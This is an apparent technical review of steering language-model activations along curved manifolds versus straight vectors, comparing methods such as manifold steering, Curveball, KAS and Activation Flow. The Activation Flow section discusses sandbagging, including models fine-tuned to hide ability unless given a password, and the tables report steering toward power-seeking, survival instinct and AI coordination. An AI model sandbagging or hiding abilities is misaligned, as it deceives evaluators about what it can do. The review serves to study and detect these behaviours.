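A steering vector can change the output on one prompt and do nothing on the next, and researchers often cite this erratic behavior as a sign of curvature. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes it to overlap between concept directions that are all straight.

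Each input has an axis that runs from its activation to the activation of a fluent output expressing the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many examples never points exactly along this axis. The part of the vector perpendicular to the axis may strengthen the target concept or favour competing ones, depending on its direction. The directions that strengthen the target concept form sensitive sectors, which are like slices of a disc around the axis. Together, the axis and the discs make a cylinder.

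The axis does not determine where the sensitive sectors are. If three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (3, 4) could be 3 units of the first concept and 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third. A sideways push has a different effect on each mixture, even though the vector is the same.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) maps the space around single inputs. In slides on the work, Gao gives the example of a request for help with a crossword, steered towards C and C++ syntax. Gao and colleagues found that the target concept appeared early in some sectors of the space around such inputs and much later in others. The sectors stayed in nearly the same place as the push along the axis grew.

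They then tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Shrinking the sideways part of the steering vector delayed the appearance of the target concept but also the breakdown of the text. When they compared pairs of inputs, the similarity of the two axes did not predict whether the concept appeared at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this result, but any irrelevant measure would also give a correlation near zero. Erratic steering is also weak evidence for curvature if overlapping straight directions can cause it too.

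### The case for staying flat

A curve can fit inside a small flat subspace. The weekday circle lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues accept that it is linear in that sense. Linear tools may therefore be enough for some purposes, such as deleting the whole plane with LEACE. Sarfati and colleagues found that reading the mean from their curved activations relies mostly on a few directions. The curve matters more when an edit has to produce a particular value, such as Thursday.

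A shape that is clear in a PCA plot may also play no part in the model's computation. Engels and colleagues mention a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers 0 to 100, found by Hanna and colleagues (2024), that turned out to have no causal role. Whether models use the weekday circle is also disputed. According to Gupta and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues (2026) show that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle in its calculation. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Feucht and colleagues found a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. The model may therefore use these representations for calendar arithmetic instead of the weekday circle.

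Most behaviours that people want to remove have no known order or shape. Refusal data, for example, usually have only two labels, which give two averages, and two points are too few to determine a curve. Graded labels would help, but they may not reveal much curvature. Bhalla and colleagues list the shape of formality, one of the concepts in their survey closest to a behavioural trait, as a line. If that line is nearly straight, adding a fixed vector already moves representations along it.

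## Steering along a fitted manifold

If the activations for a concept's values lie along a curve, an edit can follow the curve instead of cutting across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, call this manifold steering. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with short addition questions whose answers have a known order:

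| Task | Example of a question | Possible answers | Prompts | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | which day is two days after Monday | 7 | 49 | loop |
| Months | which month is four months after January | 12 | 84 | loop |
| Letters | which letter is two after M | 24 | 48 | open |
| Ages | how old Bob is if he is 5 years older than Alice, who is 7 | 91 | 909 | open |

### Fitting the curve and moving along it

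The method has five steps:

1. Run every prompt and record the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
3. Average the activations that share a correct answer. Every prompt whose answer is Friday goes into the Friday average, whichever day the prompt mentions.
4. Fit a cubic spline through the averages. This is a smooth curve, made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through each average.
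5. Give each point on the curve a coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the position in the known order. For weekdays and months, it is the angle in the plane of the first two principal components, so the data supply the order.

Let s(u) be the point on the curve with coordinate u. To steer from one value to another, the method moves u steadily from u₀ to u₁, while linear steering moves the activation itself steadily from h₀ to h₁:

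manifold path: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

linear path: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

In both cases, t runs from 0 to 1. At each step, manifold steering replaces the part of the activation that lies in the 64 dimensions and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose activations have three entries, manifold steering changes only the first two, and the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 in those two dimensions. A prompt whose answer is Tuesday might have the activation (0.62, 0.78, 7). Halfway to Friday, manifold steering gives (−0.62, 0.78, 7), which is still on the circle and has the same third entry. Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the first two entries are (−0.14, 0.17), near the centre of the circle.

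Wurgaft and colleagues steered between pairs of answers in 50 steps, on 16 prompts per task, and averaged the model's outputs over the prompts. In the weekday task, probability moved from each day to the next in calendar order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the line, the model sometimes gave unrelated tokens more probability than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* has an interactive version of the weekday test, in which steering along the straight line makes the model predict tokens that are not days.

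### A matching curve of outputs

To measure how far such outputs depart from normal, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through the model's output probabilities. For each weekday prompt, they recorded the probability of each day and put the remaining probability into an "other" category. They then averaged these distributions across prompts with the same correct answer, as they had done with the activations.

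When the correct answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday. Neighbouring days therefore have similar distributions, and the seven days' average distributions form a loop in calendar order.

The curve is fitted to the square roots of the probabilities. Because probabilities add up to 1, their square roots form a vector of length 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere. The Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is then an ordinary straight-line distance, apart from a constant:

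d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. A spline fitted directly through points on a sphere would leave the sphere between them, so Wurgaft and colleagues fit the spline in the tangent plane at the average distribution and map it back onto the sphere. They call the resulting curve the behaviour manifold.

Distances along the activation curve correlated more strongly with distances along the behaviour manifold than straight-line distances between the same activations did. The correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line for weekdays, 0.89 and 0.53 for months, 0.999 and 0.71 for letters, and 0.999 and 0.36 for ages.

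These high correlations are weaker evidence of a shared geometry than they seem. Suppose the 91 age averages were random points in activation space. A curve through them in order of age would still have steps of roughly equal length, so distances along it would grow in proportion to the difference in age. The behaviour manifold passes through the ages in the same order, so distances along the two curves would still correlate almost perfectly, while the straight-line distances would be almost uninformative. Wurgaft and colleagues leave out some overlapping pairs that would inflate the correlation, but this does not remove the effect of the shared order. A control with random points in place of the averages would show how large that effect is.

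### The energy score

Interventions provide better evidence, because they test what the model does with the points on each path. Wurgaft and colleagues score a path by how far its outputs stray from the behaviour manifold. For each steered output p, they find the nearest distribution q on the manifold and compute the Bhattacharyya distance:

D(p, q) = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical, which gives a distance of 0, and it shrinks as they diverge. The path's energy is the total of the distances at all 50 steps, so lower energy means more natural outputs.

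Suppose the normal output for each day puts 80% on that day and 10% on each of its neighbours. If a steered output is split evenly between Tuesday and Friday, the nearest normal outputs are those for Tuesday and Friday. Its overlap with each is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, so its distance from the behaviour manifold is 0.46. An output split evenly between Tuesday and Wednesday is only about 0.03 from the manifold, because the curve has a similar distribution halfway between those two days. The score therefore penalises a jump between distant days far more than a gradual move to the next day.

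| Task | Energy, manifold steering | Energy, linear steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Linear steering has 2.6 to 3.0 times the energy of manifold steering in every task. The absolute difference is small for weekdays, where the energies are 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for linear steering. Spread over 50 steps, these correspond to typical overlaps of about 0.99 and 0.98, so both paths produce fairly normal outputs most of the way. The gap is much larger for ages, where the typical overlaps are 0.90 and 0.76.

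The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Linear steering replaced all 4,096 entries with a point between two averages, which erased whatever was specific to the prompt. Manifold steering left everything outside its 64 dimensions unchanged. This may explain some of the difference in energy, and a straight path confined to the same 64 dimensions would have been a fairer comparison.

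It is also unclear how much the curvature itself contributes. The spline passes through every intermediate average, so a path from age 36 to age 91 runs through the averages for the 54 ages in between, each typical of activations that already lead to the right answer. Straight segments joining neighbouring averages would pass through the same points and, as on the ideal weekday circle, stay close to the curve between them. When Bhalla and colleagues joined neighbouring temperature averages this way, the model's words for temperature changed smoothly. Manifold steering may therefore work mainly because it visits the values in order, and the smooth bends between them may add little.

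### Working backwards from outputs

In the same study, Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold, such as the normal outputs from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. If the model's behaviour depends on the activation curve, the activations they find should lie near it.

The search started from a straight line between the two activation averages. An optimiser bent this line by moving 10 control points within the first 32 of the 64 dimensions, so that the outputs at 20 positions along the path matched the target distributions as closely as possible, averaged over 16 prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues call the result the pullback path because it carries a path from output space back to activation space.

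They measured its closeness to the activation curve with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the curve) / (sum of squared distances to the path's own mean)

A path that lies exactly on the curve scores 1. The pullback paths scored higher than straight lines in every task:

| Task | R², pullback path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
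| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is the study's best evidence that the bend in the activations matters, because the search started from a straight line and changed it using only the outputs. The straight line here also lies within the same 64 dimensions, which removes one of the problems with the energy comparison.

However, the match is partial, especially for ages. The score also counts only the directions that explain 99% of the variance of the activation curve, so it ignores deviations in other directions. For months, letters and ages, but not weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty on changes in the activations' length to keep the optimiser from using unusually long activations. The need for a penalty suggests that quite different activations can produce similar outputs.

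### Moving one coordinate at a time

A concept with two independent values needs a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues built one with a task from Park and colleagues (2025), in which a model learns an invented arrangement of words from its prompt. They placed 25 unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", on a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a list of 2,048 words produced by a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. To predict the next word, the model must work out which words are neighbours.

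They averaged the last-token activations for each grid position and fitted a thin-plate spline, the smoothest sheet that passes through all 25 averages. The sheet curved roughly like part of a sphere, but each point on it still had a row and a column coordinate. Steering along either coordinate moved the model's predictions smoothly across the grid in that direction and left the other coordinate unchanged. With linear steering, the predictions again jumped between the endpoints.

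This result is directly relevant to collateral change, because one value changed while another stayed the same. The same happened on a 9 × 9 cylinder, where one coordinate wraps around. The evidence for independent control consists of plots, with no measurement of how far the other coordinate drifted. It also covers only the two coordinates that define the grid, not the rest of the model's behaviour.

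A natural concept can have a second coordinate too. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B weekday questions with larger numbers to add, which made the model less certain of the answer. Grouping the numbers as 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 produced a stack of circles, roughly a cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles still moved through the days in order, and the outputs were less certain for the groups with larger numbers. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that uncertainty between two days moves an activation towards the centre of the weekday circle instead of around it.

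### Three metrics for steering

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all these paths as geodesics, each under a different metric. Under a metric G, a small step d from an activation h has length √(dᵀG(h)d).

| Metric | G(h) | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | I | a straight line |
| Density | I / (α·density(h) + β) | keeps to regions where ordinary activations are common |
| Pullback | JᵀgJ + εI | changes the output as little as possible on the way |

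Here I is the identity matrix, and α, β and ε are positive constants.

Under the density metric, steps are longer where ordinary activations are rare. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a step of length 1 keeps a length of about 1 where the density is 1. Where the density is 0, G is 100 times the identity and the same step has length 10. On the ideal weekday circle, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday has a Euclidean length of 1.95 and the arc 2.69. If the density is 1 along half of the straight line and 0 along the other half, the line's length under the density metric is about 0.98 + 9.75 = 10.7, so the arc is much shorter.

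The pullback metric measures a step by its effect on the output. It combines J, the Jacobian of the part of the model after the edited layer, with g, which measures distances between outputs. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) argue for this metric in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* because activations matter for steering only through the outputs they produce, so two activations with the same output should count as the same place. For example, if the output moves by 3 units for each unit of an activation's first entry and hardly changes with the second, a step of (1, 0) has length 3 and a step of (0, 1) has length almost 0. FishBack also pulls a metric back from the outputs, and *Activation Flow* (2026) describes FishBack as taking the smallest steps that reach a target probability.

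The pullback metric constrains at most seven independent directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space, because an output with seven days and an "other" category can change in at most seven independent ways. In the remaining directions, a step has length only because of the small term εI. A short path under this metric could therefore pass through activations that ordinary text never produces, as long as they have the right effect on the output.

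The path goes through Wednesday and Thursday only if one also requires the outputs to stay on the behaviour manifold. Under the metric alone, the shortest route between the Tuesday and Friday output distributions fades Tuesday out while fading Friday in, which is close to what linear steering does.

Wurgaft and colleagues saw this in a small model that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. When the target was the direct route between two output distributions, the recovered activation path left the activation curve. When the target followed the behaviour manifold, the recovered path averaged 0.29 from the curve, compared with 2.22 for a straight line. However, they computed the "outputs" in this test from each activation's distance to points on the activation curve, so part of the agreement follows from how the test was set up.

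The three metrics are best seen as a way to interpret the experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues found their paths with splines and direct optimisation, and did not compute shortest paths under the density or pullback metric.

### Steering a model's estimate of a distribution

Sarfati and colleagues tested steering on a continuous quantity, the mean that Llama-3.2-1B infers from a long list of normally distributed numbers. They tried to change the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100.

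Linear steering added half the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700. This moved the mean of the predictions to about 500, but it also made their standard deviation much larger than 100, a clear case of collateral change. Steering along a spline through the average activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

They also tried steering with probe directions, using a probe with a separate weight vector for each mean. Moving activations along the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 also distorted the spread. A second version changed direction gradually, following a smooth curve through the probe vectors, and preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500. A set of good probes may therefore be enough for steering over a limited range.

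Controlling both the mean and the standard deviation takes more data. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve to activations with different means and another to activations with different standard deviations, then added the two displacements to predict the activation for a new combination. The predictions did not match the real activations. Setting both values therefore requires examples of many combinations, as in the grid experiment. A grid with five values for each of three properties would have 125 combinations.

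Another of their experiments complicates the idea of a natural path. They gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700 without changing the standard deviation. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. So when the model revises its own estimate, it also leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100. An edit that widens the spread is wrong if the aim is a confident prediction of 500, but the wider spread may be reasonable for a model that has just received conflicting evidence.

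### Early and late layers

The effect of steering also depends on where the edit is made. Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday test with the same arithmetic questions but steered at layer 2, at the token that names the day in the question. The output still changed as the activation moved around the circle, but in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and changing rapidly between days. A small move along the circle affected layer 28 about 3.6 times as much between days as it did near a day.

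The probabilities changed smoothly when the edit was made at layer 28 and the last token, as in the work of Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how few computations remain between that layer and the output, so that a change in the activation translates fairly directly into a change in the probabilities. After an edit at an earlier layer, the remaining computation can amplify some differences and suppress others.

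They also measured how often steering gave the correct new answer at each layer. Steering the day in the question worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never from layer 22 on. Steering at the answer token never worked before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. So the model has largely finished the calculation by layer 28, and the curve there describes the answer it is about to give.

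Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have fully computed the concept's geometry. This is reasonable for controlling an answer, but it doesn't show whether following a curve helps to control an intermediate step of reasoning. They list that question as future work.

### From weekdays to behavioural traits

Both methods in the main comparison start and end at the same averages, apart from the entries outside the 64 dimensions. Someone who only wants to change a Tuesday answer into a Friday answer gains little from the curve, because they can go straight to the Friday average. The curve helps with the values between the endpoints, which matter when an edit should change a behaviour by a moderate amount.

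Even there, one could use the average for the intermediate value if it has examples. A curve would be more useful if it could reach values without examples. One could test this by leaving some ages out of the fit and steering to them, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve through every age.

The energy score also depends on the tasks, because the behaviour manifold comes from the model's outputs on the same questions. A low score means the steered outputs look like normal answers to those questions. It does not measure fluency over several sentences or other abilities. The score also counts a path from Tuesday to Friday through Wednesday as natural, which suits a calendar but may not suit every concept.

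Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose concepts whose values appear directly in the output, and name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as cases still to test. Sycophancy has no tokens that name its values, so there is no obvious way to build the behaviour manifold from next-token probabilities. Sycophancy also shows in whole replies, and the experiments covered only the next token.

Oozeer and colleagues point out that fitting the spline requires labelled averages, an order for them, and a decision about whether the curve closes. They also note that the spline gives no path for an activation that is not on the curve. For sycophancy, a researcher could collect replies rated from mild to extreme, but would first have to check that the ratings measure one quantity, because flattering a user and giving in to a false claim might lie on different curves. Even a well-fitted curve would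 only let the researcher change the amount of sycophancy, not remove the concept from the activations.

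## Curved steering without a known ordering of values

Most behaviours have no ordered list of values, only examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't. Several methods try to use the shape of activation space with only these examples, or replace the ordering with something easier to get, such as correct answers.

| Method | What it needs | What it does to an activation |
|---|---|---|
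| Subspace-projected steering | a steering direction and a sample of activations | adds one vector |
| Curveball | two labelled sets of activations | moves it in curved coordinates and maps it back |
| Kernelized Activation Steering | two labelled sets of activations | moves it towards similar examples of one set and away from the other |
| Riemannian steering | a list of answer words, a start and an end | replaces it with points on a learned path |
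| Activation Flow | questions with correct answers | sets its component along one direction |
| Basin-aware steering | a steering vector | adds the vector at a strength chosen for each activation |

### Projecting the direction onto a subspace

The simplest of these keeps the straight line and changes only its direction. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, wanted to stop reasoning models from working on a problem for longer than it needs. Their method projects the steering direction v onto the leading principal components of the activations:

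v' = UUᵀv

The columns of U are the components. If activations vary widely in their first two entries and hardly at all in the third, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0, 0). This removes the part of v that would move activations to values they rarely take.

The result is still the same vector for every activation, and a flat subspace only roughly approximates a curved surface. For example, the centre of the weekday circle lies in the circle's plane, so this projection wouldn't keep an edit away from the centre.

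### Curveball

The Curveball method of Raval and colleagues uses kernel PCA to find curved coordinates. Kernel PCA adds features to each activation, such as squares and products of its entries, and then runs ordinary PCA in this larger space. A straight line in the larger space usually corresponds to a curve in the original activation space.

With 4,096 entries, an activation has about 8.4 million such features, but PCA needs only the dot products between activations. A kernel is a formula that gives these dot products directly. Curveball uses

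k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p, with p = 2 or 3

When x and y are single numbers, γ = 1 and p = 2, this is 1 + 2xy + x²y², which equals the dot product of (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·y, y²).

The method works as follows:

1. Fit kernel PCA to activations from both classes and keep 20 coordinates.
2. Average the coordinates within each class, and let e be the unit vector from the unwanted class to the wanted one.
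3. Compute the coordinates z of a new activation h, and add a·e to them.
4. Map the old and the new coordinates back to activation space with an approximate return map R.
5. Add the difference to the activation: h' = h + R(z + a·e) − R(z).

The return map has to be approximate because most points in the larger space don't correspond to any activation. Suppose the features of a number x are x and x². The numbers 0 and 2 then have the features (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the point halfway between them is (1, 2). No number has these features, because the square of 1 is 1, not 2. The closest match is x = 1.37, to two decimal places.

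Raval and colleagues describe two return maps. One is a regression from coordinates to activations. The other averages the training activations, giving more weight to those with similar coordinates, so its output always stays within the range of the training data.

Because step 5 subtracts one reconstruction from another, any error that is the same at both points cancels, and an edit of strength zero changes nothing. Errors that differ between the two points become part of the edit. The part of h that the coordinates miss stays fixed while the rest moves along a curve, so the missed part may end up pointing the wrong way. Similarly, an arrow that points straight up at the North Pole would lie flat along the ground at the equator if carried there without being turned.

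Raval and colleagues used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, to compare Curveball with adding the difference in means. The first four rows below show the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The last four show the rise in a trait score out of 100, which another language model assigned to open-ended replies.

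| Behaviour or trait | Phi, addition | Phi, Curveball | Llama, addition | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

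Curveball did better than addition on seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones. The comparison varied the steering strength but used one fixed layer per model. Addition barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers, yet it raised Phi's trait scores by 61 to 90 points, so its weak multiple-choice results on Phi may come from the choice of layer or the range of strengths. The scores measure only the target trait, not whether either method made the text less coherent.

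In a test on artificial data, two classes lay on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. At high curvature, Curveball's edits were about a third as far from the data as addition's, but at low curvature the two methods performed similarly. The test measured distance to the nearest training points, which favours Curveball because the return map it used here averages training points.

Curveball must compare every new activation with all its training activations. With 2,000 training activations of 2,048 entries each, one pass takes about 4 million multiplications, while adding a fixed vector takes 2,048 additions. That is still small next to the roughly one billion multiplications that a 1-billion-parameter model performs per token. Raval and colleagues warn that the method may slow generation but give no timings.

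### Kernelized Activation Steering

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, avoid the return map by never leaving activation space. Their method (KAS) uses a kernel only to measure how similar an activation h is to the examples aᵢ with the unwanted behaviour and the examples bⱼ with the wanted one:

score(h) = average of k(h, bⱼ) − average of k(h, aᵢ)

The edit moves h a fixed distance in the direction that raises this score fastest. With the plain dot product as the kernel, that direction is the difference in means, so KAS includes ordinary addition as a special case. The default kernel is

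k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical activations and shrinks with distance. Each wanted example then attracts h and each unwanted example repels it, and distant examples count for less.

Suppose each activation is a single number, with the unwanted examples at 0 and the wanted ones split evenly between −4 and 4. Both groups have a mean of 0, so adding the difference in means does nothing. With σ = 3, KAS pushes an activation at 1 towards 4 and one at −1 towards −4.

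The advantage may be smaller in thousands of dimensions, where distances between points tend to be similar. Abdullaev and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples, where the kernel is exp(−½) ≈ 0.61. If every example were at this distance from h, all the weights would be equal and the edit would again be the difference in means. The difference between KAS and addition therefore depends on how much these distances vary.

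Abdullaev and colleagues' multiple-choice test is a fairer test of addition than the Curveball experiments. They used Gemma-2-9B-IT with a system prompt that discouraged the target behaviour. For each method, they chose the layer and strength on 50 validation questions per behaviour, then tested the method on 50 others. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the behaviour. CHaRS is the clustered transport method described earlier.

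| Behaviour | Unsteered | Addition | Curveball | CHaRS | KAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 58.5 |

Once addition was tuned, Curveball beat it by less than 2 points on two behaviours and lost by 12 and 18 points on the other two. KAS came first on all four, though by less than a point on coordination. No method changed sycophancy or survival instinct by even one point.

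On the three behaviours in the table other than coordination, KAS scores 5 to 11 points above the next-best method, but these leads are hard to judge with only 50 questions per behaviour. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried an approximation of KAS that needs less computation, based on 64 of the examples and with its own choice of layer and strength. It scored 51.8% on corrigibility, 8 points above the exact method, so differences of this size can arise without a more accurate model of the geometry. The test also scores only the answer token, so it doesn't measure the quality of longer text. Like Curveball, KAS compares each new activation with every stored example.

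### Riemannian steering with a learned metric

Curveball and KAS infer the shape of the space from where activations lie. Oozeer and colleagues instead learn the shape from the outputs that activations produce, which lets them approximate the pullback metric with little computation. They test their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same kinds of questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages as the spline experiments.

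1. Run about 1,000 prompts, recording the activation at layer 28 and the probability of each possible answer, plus one "other" category.
2. Train an autoencoder on the activations so that the straight-line distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the two outputs. The encoder is the half that computes the codes.
3. Give each small step d in activation space the length √(‖Jd‖² + ε‖d‖²), where J is the encoder's Jacobian and ε is a small constant.
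4. Join the start and end activations by a chain of 50 steps, and adjust the points between them to make the chain as short as possible.
5. Replace the model's activation with each point on the chain in turn.

Oozeer and colleagues call the method label-free because they train the encoder without labels for the prompts or an order for the answers. The method still needs a separate encoder for each task and a list of answer words, which a behaviour such as sycophancy lacks. The experiments also use labels to choose the start and end points, which are averages over prompts with the same correct answer.

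In return, the metric covers the whole space, so unlike a spline path, a learned path can start from any activation.

The table shows each path's energy and the probability of the intended answer at the end of the path. Energy is lower when outputs stay closer to normal ones. The straight line and the spline had the same final probability in every task.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Final probability, straight line or spline | Final probability, learned path |
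|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The learned path had the lowest energy on weekdays and months and the highest on letters and ages. It passed through 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline.

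The higher final probabilities can't be due to the path, because all three methods aim for the same average activation at the end. However, the learned method replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the other two replace only its part in 64 dimensions. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven. They also trained encoders on the 64-dimensional activations, but none of the 22 settings they tried steered better than a straight line. Comparing the learned method with a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions would show what the learned metric adds, but they leave that test to future work.

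The two baselines, a straight line and a spline, move within the same 64 dimensions, which allows a comparison that was missing from the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. Their energies are close in every task, so much of the spline's earlier advantage may have come from how much of the activation each method replaced. The weekday and letter results are weak evidence for this because both baselines often failed to make the intended answer the most likely one, but they always succeeded on months and ages.

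Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact pullback metric for weekdays. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This suggests that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric, although two paths that both stayed close to a straight line would differ just as little.

Finding a path took about 30 seconds with the encoder and 3 minutes with the exact metric. One can compute paths between fixed endpoints in advance, but each new starting activation requires a new search, which is too slow to repeat for every token.

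### Activation Flow

*Activation Flow* (2026) also works backwards from outputs, but the end result is a single direction. It addresses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The difference in means needs activations from honest answers, which a sandbagging model doesn't provide. Despite the name, the method does not train a generative model of activations. It uses questions with known answers to calculate a shift that makes the model answer correctly:

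1. For each question, set target scores in which the correct answer is 5 above the best wrong one.
2. Compute how the answer scores respond to a small vector x added to the activation of every question at one layer. These responses form a Jacobian J.
3. Change x by the smallest amount that moves all the scores a little towards their targets.
4. Recompute J at the new point and repeat.
5. At run time, set each activation's component along the direction of x to a fixed value.

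Step 3 can require large moves in directions that barely affect the scores. Suppose the scores change by 4 per unit along one direction and by 0.1 per unit along another. A change of 2 along the first requires a move of 0.5, while a change of only 0.5 along the second requires a move of 5. The preferred version keeps only the five directions that affect the scores most. It doesn't reach the targets exactly, but it usually works better on new questions.

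The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each made to sandbag both by a prompt and, separately, by fine-tuning that hides its ability unless the user gives a password. Using 40 labelled questions, the edit raised average accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same answers reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. The edit stores 3,584 numbers for Qwen, while the fine-tuning baseline trains about 10 million.

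The direction it found was nearly perpendicular to the honest difference in means, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05. Forty questions with four answers each give 160 scores to match, which leaves 3,424 of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions free. Correct outputs are therefore weak evidence that an activation resembles those produced by ordinary text, and nothing in the method keeps x close to such activations. Accuracy on four-choice questions also doesn't measure how the edit affects free-form writing.

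### Basins that correct small errors

An unusual activation may do little harm if later layers move it back towards ordinary ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They took an activation from real text, drew a circle through it centred on the origin of activation space, and passed every point on the circle through several layers. They call a region a basin if neighbouring points in it stay close together after these layers, which means that a small change to the activation has little effect on later layers. There was usually a barrier between two real activations, a stretch where neighbouring points spread apart.

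Artificial activations behaved differently from real ones, even with the same mean and covariance. Pairs of them usually shared one basin with no barrier. They also shrank in length at many layers, while real activations grew moderately. A simple threshold on this growth separated the two kinds almost perfectly at the best layer of each model. Matching means and covariances, as the full Gaussian transport map does, is therefore not enough to make later layers process activations as they would real ones.

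As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, but the evidence is indirect, because an activation can move into an ordinary region without regaining the content it had before an edit.

They then used the basins to choose a steering strength. To make the next token Chinese, they added the difference between average Chinese and average English activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The basin method searches along this direction for the low point of the next basin and moves each activation there. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 tokens from each source for which the model's top choice was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining top choices were neutral, such as punctuation.

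| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web text: Chinese | Web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference of means | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Low point of the next basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The basin method gains 1 point over tuned addition on Wikipedia and 3 points on web text. The Wikipedia gain would appear to be 10 points if the comparison used untuned addition. The basin method needs no tuning, but it has to pass many trial activations through several layers for each token. The test did not check whether the Chinese text made sense.

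If later layers do correct small errors, an edit that lands slightly off the manifold should do little harm, and a curved path should help mainly when the edit is strong. The experiments with splines and learned metrics edit layer 28 of 32, which leaves few layers to correct errors, so they may overstate the harm a straight-line edit would do earlier in the model.

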